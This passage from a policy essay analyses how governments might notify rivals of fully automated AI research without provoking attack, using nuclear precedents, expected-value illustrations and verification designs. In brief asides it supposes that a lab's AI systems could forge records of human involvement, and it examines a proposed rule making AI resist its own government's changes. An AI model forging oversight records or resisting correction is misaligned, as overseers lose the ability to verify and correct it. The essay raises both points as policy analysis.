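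In September, Grossi said that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA: Almost no nuclear inspections in Iran for six months*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access and warned that nobody had verified the stockpile (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). Stephen N R writes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has meanwhile raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent. The war had not ended by early December.

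Iran's case gives some support to both sides of the argument. Inspections gave its enemies a detailed picture of a programme that they later bombed. But for most of two decades, Iran's rivals knew a great deal about the programme and did not bomb it, and Iran had damaged its own credibility by concealing the programme at first. The clearest lesson is that an attack cuts off the attacker's information. A rival that struck an AI laboratory could expect to lose its inspectors, its hotline and any future notices just when it most wanted to know whether the attack had worked.

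The 2025 strikes on Iran also broke with an older pattern. Up to 2011, when the Belfer Center published its brief, states had used targeted strikes against enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, but not against countries on the threshold of a weapon. The brief argues that hitting an advanced programme may only speed it up, because the country already has the skills to rebuild and now has more reason to. Under that pattern, a government that gave notice when its work was nearly finished would have been safer than one that gave notice early, but it would be rash to rely on this after 2025.

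### Secrets that left no record

Historians can study only the secret nuclear programmes that were eventually revealed. In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang calls states that pursue nuclear weapons covertly "hiders". He has said that most of them get caught, naming Libya, Iraq and Syria, and he considers South Africa the only one to have succeeded. South Africa built several bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them, and announced this in 1993.

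Three of those four programmes were discovered, which makes discovery look like the usual result. If two more states had run secret programmes and closed them without telling anyone, the true rate would be three in six. South Africa's programme would also be unknown if the government had said nothing in 1993. The historical record therefore exaggerates the risk of discovery, though nobody can say by how much.

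Even South Africa, which hid its programme more successfully than any other state in the record, did not keep it completely secret. According to Fuhrmann, the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a nuclear test in the 1970s and asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States did not respond positively, which is partly why the programme survived.

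Much covert sabotage is probably missing from the nuclear record too, because victims may not recognise it or talk about it. The record is therefore least complete for the kind of attack that a government considering a notice has most reason to expect.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Automated research has no equivalent of a test explosion. When China tested its bomb, eleven of the thirteen American stations that could detect the electromagnetic pulse did so. Aircraft collected debris, and within days analysts knew what the bomb was made of. The news was public, easy to verify and impossible to reverse, and it greatly weakened the argument for preventive attack. A rival that received a notice of automated research could not confirm it by collecting debris. No later event would clearly show that an attack had become useless, so the temptation to attack might last much longer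 than it did with China.

Governments ran most of these nuclear programmes, whereas American AI laboratories are private companies with foreign customers. A strike on their computers would disrupt hospitals, banks and other businesses, possibly including some in the attacker's own country. Civilian status did not protect Osirak or the power plant at Bushehr, which a West German contractor was building to produce electricity. A company would also keep publishing and selling for its own reasons, so its rivals would know much more about its progress than the United States knew about China's nuclear progress in 1963, and they would learn less from an official notice.

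Fuhrmann and Kreps deliberately studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their finding that retaliation fails to deter is weak evidence about an attack on the United States or China, which both have them. States have considered attacking nuclear-armed countries. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first test. But the only actual attack of this kind in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin.

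The balance of power is also different. *Unfair Fights*, a statistical study of rivals pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that the risk of preventive conflict is greatest when a dominant power confronts a weak but rising state, and that states approaching equality are less dangerous than scholars had long assumed. The United States and China are much closer to equals than the United States and Iraq were. In addition, the attacker in 1981, 2007 and 2025 already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop an enemy from getting them. A rival that attacked the leading AI laboratory would be trying to stop someone else from gaining an advantage it lacked itself. There are far fewer precedents for this. One is Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980, which did little damage.

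Software can also outlast the building that houses it. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main bottleneck, so Israel had to destroy only one building in each country, whereas Iran had at least six important sites. Malin adds that bombing rarely destroys what a country's scientists know. A trained model is even easier to preserve, because engineers can copy its weights to another city in hours, and the copy already contains much of the skill for which Iraq relied on people. Advanced chips are harder to replace. An attack that destroyed enough of them could slow automated research for months even if every model survived. A rival would gain most by attacking while the leader's chips were still concentrated in a few places.

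## Ways to give notice that lower the risk of attack

Most governments that announced nuclear progress without being attacked did so when an attack would have been too late or too dangerous. A government that wants to warn its rival of automated research before that point has to make attack unattractive in some other way.

A rival attacks if the expected benefit of attacking, p × d × e × L, exceeds the cost, C. Here p is the rival's belief that the crossing has happened, d is the chance of a decisive lead, e is the chance that an attack works, and L is the loss the rival fears. In the earlier illustration, a prompt notice raised the expected benefit from 6 to 19, above the cost of 10. The designs in the table change different quantities and are meant to keep the benefit from exceeding the cost.

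| Design | Who tells whom, and when | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The leading government tells its rival, months before it expects the crossing | Gives the rival a reason to wait |
| Confidential notice | One leader tells the other privately, soon after the crossing | Political pressure to respond, and C |
| Reciprocal reports | Both governments answer the same questions on fixed dates | p, and d if the two sides are close |
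| Notice with a pause | The leading government reports the crossing and shows that the research has stopped | d |
| Limited inspection | Inspectors tell both governments only whether a laboratory has crossed | p, without raising e |
| Promise of restraint | The leading government says what it will do with its lead, before or with the notice | L |

### Before the threshold

Suppose a government tells its rival that one of the government's laboratories has a 60 percent chance of fully automating its research within six months. If the rival attacks at once, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 and the attack costs 10, for a net gain of 2. If it waits, it can attack once it is certain that the laboratory has succeeded, for a net gain of 10. The chance of that is 60 percent, so waiting is worth 6, and the rival should wait.

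But the rival will do better to wait only if it also expects to hear about the crossing. If it thought it had only a 30 percent chance of finding out, waiting would be worth 1.8, and it would do better to attack at once. The laboratory must also stay about as vulnerable as it is now. If e fell from 0.4 to 0.25 over the six months, waiting would be worth only 1.5. A government that gave an early warning and then rushed to protect its laboratory could therefore provoke an attack.

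Early notice therefore gains time, but the second notice is just as dangerous unless the two governments reach an agreement before it. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. American leaders could present the slowdown as a response to their own safety worries to avoid appearing to give in to threats. The deal would be easier to reach before either country had a laboratory doing research at several times its previous speed.

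Forecasts are often wrong, though. Sam Altman has publicly set a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but if a government based official warnings on such goals, people might soon stop taking the warnings seriously. Officials may also lack the information to give better warnings. In Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Bessent says that the American government's reviews of AI models are voluntary, although the government reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory continues despite safety concerns. An early American notice would therefore depend heavily on what the companies chose to tell the government.

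### Telling only the rival

A private message spares the recipient's leaders a public humiliation and lets them ask questions before they commit to a response. It also reaches fewer governments. If each of five governments had an independent 3 percent chance of attacking on learning of the crossing, telling all five would create about a 14 percent chance of at least one attack.

Giving notice privately can also make an attack less politically damaging for the attacker. If a government had publicly given honest warning of a dangerous development, a rival that then sabotaged the laboratory would look like the aggressor. If the notice had been secret, the victim would first have to explain what it had lost. Syria was in that position in 2007, when few leaders criticised the bombing of its hidden reactor.

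The sender could leave a sealed, dated copy of the notice with a neutral government, which could publish it after an attack. The copy would also let the sender prove that it had tried to disclose that it had crossed the threshold, if the notice never reached the right people and the rival's spies found the laboratory first. It would not deter sabotage that the victim mistook for an equipment failure.

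A neutral government could receive technical details that the sender would never give its rival, check them, and tell the rival only its conclusion. It would need people who understand frontier AI, computers that neither side could break into, and the trust of both governments, and few countries could offer all three.

It would be hard to persuade the Trump administration to accept an international agency. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen in November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The administration might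 more readily accept a single country acting at the request of both sides.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments already have the beginnings of a direct route. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the resulting talks as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration.

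Bessent told Axios that his discussions with Vice Premier He Lifeng before the September summit covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Each government can report such dangers without admitting to a plan to outgrow the other.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). China's public summary did not list those subjects. If the two governments agreed on how to assess models, a test for automated research would fit naturally into that assessment, because both would then know what a positive result meant.

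After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides gave different accounts of what the presidents had said about AI. Bessent announced an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military operations (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

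Even as the American account describes it, the understanding would do little to protect a laboratory. A rival is more likely to respond to a notice with covert sabotage than with a major military operation, and people would probably order the sabotage with or without the understanding.

The incident channel is also an awkward way to report automated research. Bessent has described it as a way to communicate when something goes wrong, so an official who receives a message there will assume an emergency. It would be better to give the news in the regular dialogue, as one item on a long agenda. The channel would be more useful after the notice. If the laboratory lost power a week later, its government could ask the rival about it before assuming sabotage, and the rival could deny involvement before anyone retaliated. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami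 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### Reports on fixed dates

Reciprocal reporting would make notice routine. Both governments might state every few months how much of their laboratories' research runs without human correction and whether people still choose the projects. A believable report of no crossing lowers p. A report of a crossing would cause less alarm if the recipient expected to file a similar one soon, because it would have less reason to fear a decisive lead.

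Fixed dates also put some time between the crossing and the notice. In the earlier example, the laboratory became harder to damage each month, so an attack was worthwhile only for a little under four months after the crossing. The rival would always hear in time to attack if reports were quarterly, but if they were half-yearly and the crossing was equally likely on any day, it would hear too late in about 37 percent of cases. A government that waited for the agreed date would not be hiding anything, unlike one that chose to delay. However, half-yearly reports are worse for anyone worried about loss of control, who might not learn of the crossing until almost six months after it happened.

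The exchange would be unequal because American laboratories are ahead and Washington would have more to reveal. Bessent said after Shenzhen that they need to keep that lead. But each side could report on what the other worries about most. Bessent has complained that Chinese laboratories let anyone download models without guardrails that are "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones. China could give notice before such releases in return for American reports on automated research. This would give Washington a reason to take part even if Chinese laboratories were years away from automating their own work.

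Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects cooperation to start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive (EconoTimes). Chan warns that distrust could hinder cooperation. Early reports could cover only heavy assistance, which companies in both countries discuss openly. Officials would then have practice sending and reading reports before any contained alarming news.

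### A notice joined to a pause

A government could report that a laboratory had automated its research and then halted it. A leader that starts six months ahead and moves at five times its rival's pace would be 18 months ahead after three months and 42 months ahead after nine. If it stopped all research at the end of the third month while the rival continued at the same pace, its lead after nine months would be only 12 months. The rival would have much less reason to expect the leader to gain a decisive lead, and the leader's staff would have six months to find out whether their systems are safe.

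The leader would give up a great deal by pausing. If the pause lasted another year, the rival would catch up and could automate its own research while the leader stood still. The pause would therefore have to end before then or bind the rival once it reached the same threshold. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wants safeguards against a bad actor using a coordinated slowdown to get ahead in secret.

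Those safeguards would be difficult to build, because training runs are easy to hide and proving that everyone has stopped requires more than detection. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification can work, but adds that such systems took decades to build and that the world does not have that long.

A halt to automated research would be harder to verify than a halt to large training runs. If automated experiments needed only 5 percent of a laboratory's chips, an inspector who could measure its total research computing only to within 10 percent could not tell whether the experiments had stopped. The laboratory might also officially put people back in charge while its AI systems kept making the real decisions.

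Anthropic has since taken steps of its own that a foreign government might want to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay is meant to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful).

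A foreign intelligence agency might find some evidence of the delayed training run, such as unusually low power use at a data centre or a report from an employee. But smaller-scale research continues, and chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so the data centre may look as busy as ever. The agency would also need to know when the run was originally due to start, which it might learn from intercepted schedules or a source inside the company, but not from satellite pictures.

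The 14-day wait is very hard to observe from outside. To verify it, a foreign government would need records of who used the new model and for what, and a way to confirm that the records were complete. The two sides would also have to agree on when a model counts as finished and how much it must change before it counts as new. Anthropic has made no commitment to a foreign government and can end the experiment at any time.

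Still, a mandatory wait could be very useful for notification, because it would give officials time to notify a rival after tests had shown that a model could automate research but before the laboratory had used it to do so. They would report a test result instead of a forecast, and the lead would not yet have started to grow. If a laboratory produced a new model every eight weeks, a two-week wait would take up at most a quarter of each model's time as the best available. If each generation took only two weeks to build, the wait could halve the pace of recursive improvement.

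Two weeks is a short time for negotiations, and a rival that knew when the wait would end might treat that date as its last chance to attack. Extending the wait while talks continued would remove the deadline, but it would let the rival delay the laboratory indefinitely. The two governments would have to set a limit on the extension in advance.

### Inspections that don't help an attacker

An inspection is useful only if it has a good chance of detecting an automated laboratory. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a crossing at 0.3, and inspectors wrongly accuse an ordinary laboratory 5 percent of the time. If they recognise an automated laboratory 80 percent of the time, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate to about 0.08 and its expected benefit from attacking from 6 to less than 2. If they recognise one only 20 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.27 and the benefit to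 5.3, so a rival that would lose 5 by attacking would still attack.

However, thorough inspectors learn things that would help an attacker, a problem Coe and Vaynman found throughout arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to have more insight into data centres. They separately suggest that high-end chips be able to report their location, to keep them away from terrorists and smugglers. A rival with access to the location reports could see where the leader's computing power is. Any monitoring of automated research would have to keep information about activity in data centres separate from information about where the chips are.

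Large data centres are hard to hide, so a government has more to lose by revealing which one runs the automated research than by revealing where they all are. Inspectors could visit every large site on an agreed list, so that a visit would not show which site was the important one. For example, suppose an attacker could strike two of ten sites and would have a 60 percent chance of stopping the research if it hit the right one. If it had to guess, its chance would fall to 12 percent, and in the illustration its expected benefit from attacking would fall from 28.5 to 5.7. The inspectors would know more than they reported, so they would have to be people whom neither government could easily recruit or coerce.

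Instruments could replace some of the inspectors. The AI equivalent of the missile treaty's sensor might be a sealed computer that examines a laboratory's logs and reports only whether people chose the experiments. Both sides would have to inspect the computer beforehand, and someone would have to verify that the logs were genuine. The laboratory's own AI systems might be good at forging records of human involvement, and they would probably get better at it as they learned to do more of the research.

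Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one wants governments to threaten sabotage. If neither side is confident that the other is complying with an agreement, each is under pressure to break it first. A government could begin this research before deciding whether to send notices, and a working verification tool would make that decision easier.

### Promises and transfers

The leader could also try to reduce the loss that the rival fears by promising to share the wealth its AI produces, or never to use its lead to overthrow the rival's government. Such promises raise the commitment problem again. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work.

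One possible exception is a promise written into the AI itself. Delaney suggests the United States could add a rule to its model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The rule would forbid American AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to create a new AI without the same safeguard. The United States could then break its promise only by defeating its own AI systems.

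This is an interesting idea with serious problems. The rival would have to confirm that the models really followed the rule, which nobody can reliably do even with full access to a model. If models build their successors, the rule would also have to survive every generation. If each new model had a 98 percent chance of keeping it, the chance of it lasting 20 generations would be about 67 percent. The rule also requires AI systems that resist their own government's attempts to change them, which is close to what people worried about loss of control fear. Delaney expects that the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself this much.

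A leader can make a more credible offer by giving something away now. In the worked example of Powell's model, the leader's chance of winning a war rose from 50 to 90 percent, and no promise could prevent an attack. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal becomes possible if that chance rises to no more than about 83 percent. The leader could first hand over enough chips, models or research methods to hold its chance to that level, and would still keep a large advantage. The rival would not have to trust the leader, because the transfer would make the rival stronger whatever the leader did later.

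Current American policy goes in the opposite direction. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne. Giving a rival a model capable of automated research also raises a safety concern, because the rival could use it to start its own recursion. Chips would be safer to give than models if the recipient agreed to let someone monitor their use.

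The leader may also have selfish reasons to keep its word. Delaney points out that crushing China could divert American resources from very fast economic growth, sacrifice gains from trade and put American cities at risk if some Chinese missiles survived. The leader could state these reasons in its notice, which might persuade a rival more than assurances of goodwill would. These reasons would be weakest if the leader expected to win while losing almost nothing.

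### The dispute over hardening

Hardening a laboratory is the most direct way to lower e, but specialists disagree about whether it makes an attack less likely. The *AGI Rideout Strategy* by Frelinger and Mueller calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They believe the race to AGI is dangerous and is driven by the expectation that the first country to get there will gain an overwhelming, lasting advantage. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

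Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation. They argue that the leader's vulnerability keeps the peace, because a rival that can always disrupt a dangerous project later has no need to do so now. For Delaney, whether to harden depends on the outcome one wants, and people who prefer an American race to a standoff of mutual threats have reason to protect data centres in advance and spread training across many sites.

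The illustration gives some support to both sides. Halving e from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the rival's expected benefit from attacking after a prompt notice from 19 to 9.5, just below the cost of attacking. But if the new defences convinced the rival that the leader intended to race ahead, raising d from 0.5 to only 0.53, an attack would be worthwhile again. Hardening would have to bring e well below 0.2 to leave a comfortable margin, and a rival that saw the hardening coming would have a reason to attack before it was finished.

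Whether security work provokes a rival depends largely on when it happens and what it protects. Better locks, staff vetting and network security at an AI company are ordinary precautions against criminals, and a government that improved them years before a crossing would give its rival little to react to. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. That advice conflicts with their wish to keep projects open to disruption, since a network that keeps out a skilled criminal is also harder for a foreign agency to sabotage. An underground data centre that a government starts building in the month it gives notice is much more provocative, and would take years to offer any protection.

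Frelinger and Mueller's other recommendation, finding ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, raises fewer of these difficulties, and the rival could adopt it too. A country that can keep its power grid, communications and armed forces working against AI-enabled attacks has less to lose from another country's lead. If such defences halved d, a prompt notice would raise the expected benefit of attack to only 9.5, even if the laboratory remained just as vulnerable.

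Bessent has said that the United States needs to "start worrying more about resilience and defense" alongside the race for better models. He was talking about American systems, but a government planning to send a notice would also have an interest in its rival's resilience. It could offer to help, for instance by disclosing software flaws that its AI systems had found in equipment both countries use. Its intelligence agencies would probably object, because they might be using the same flaws to watch the rival's reaction.
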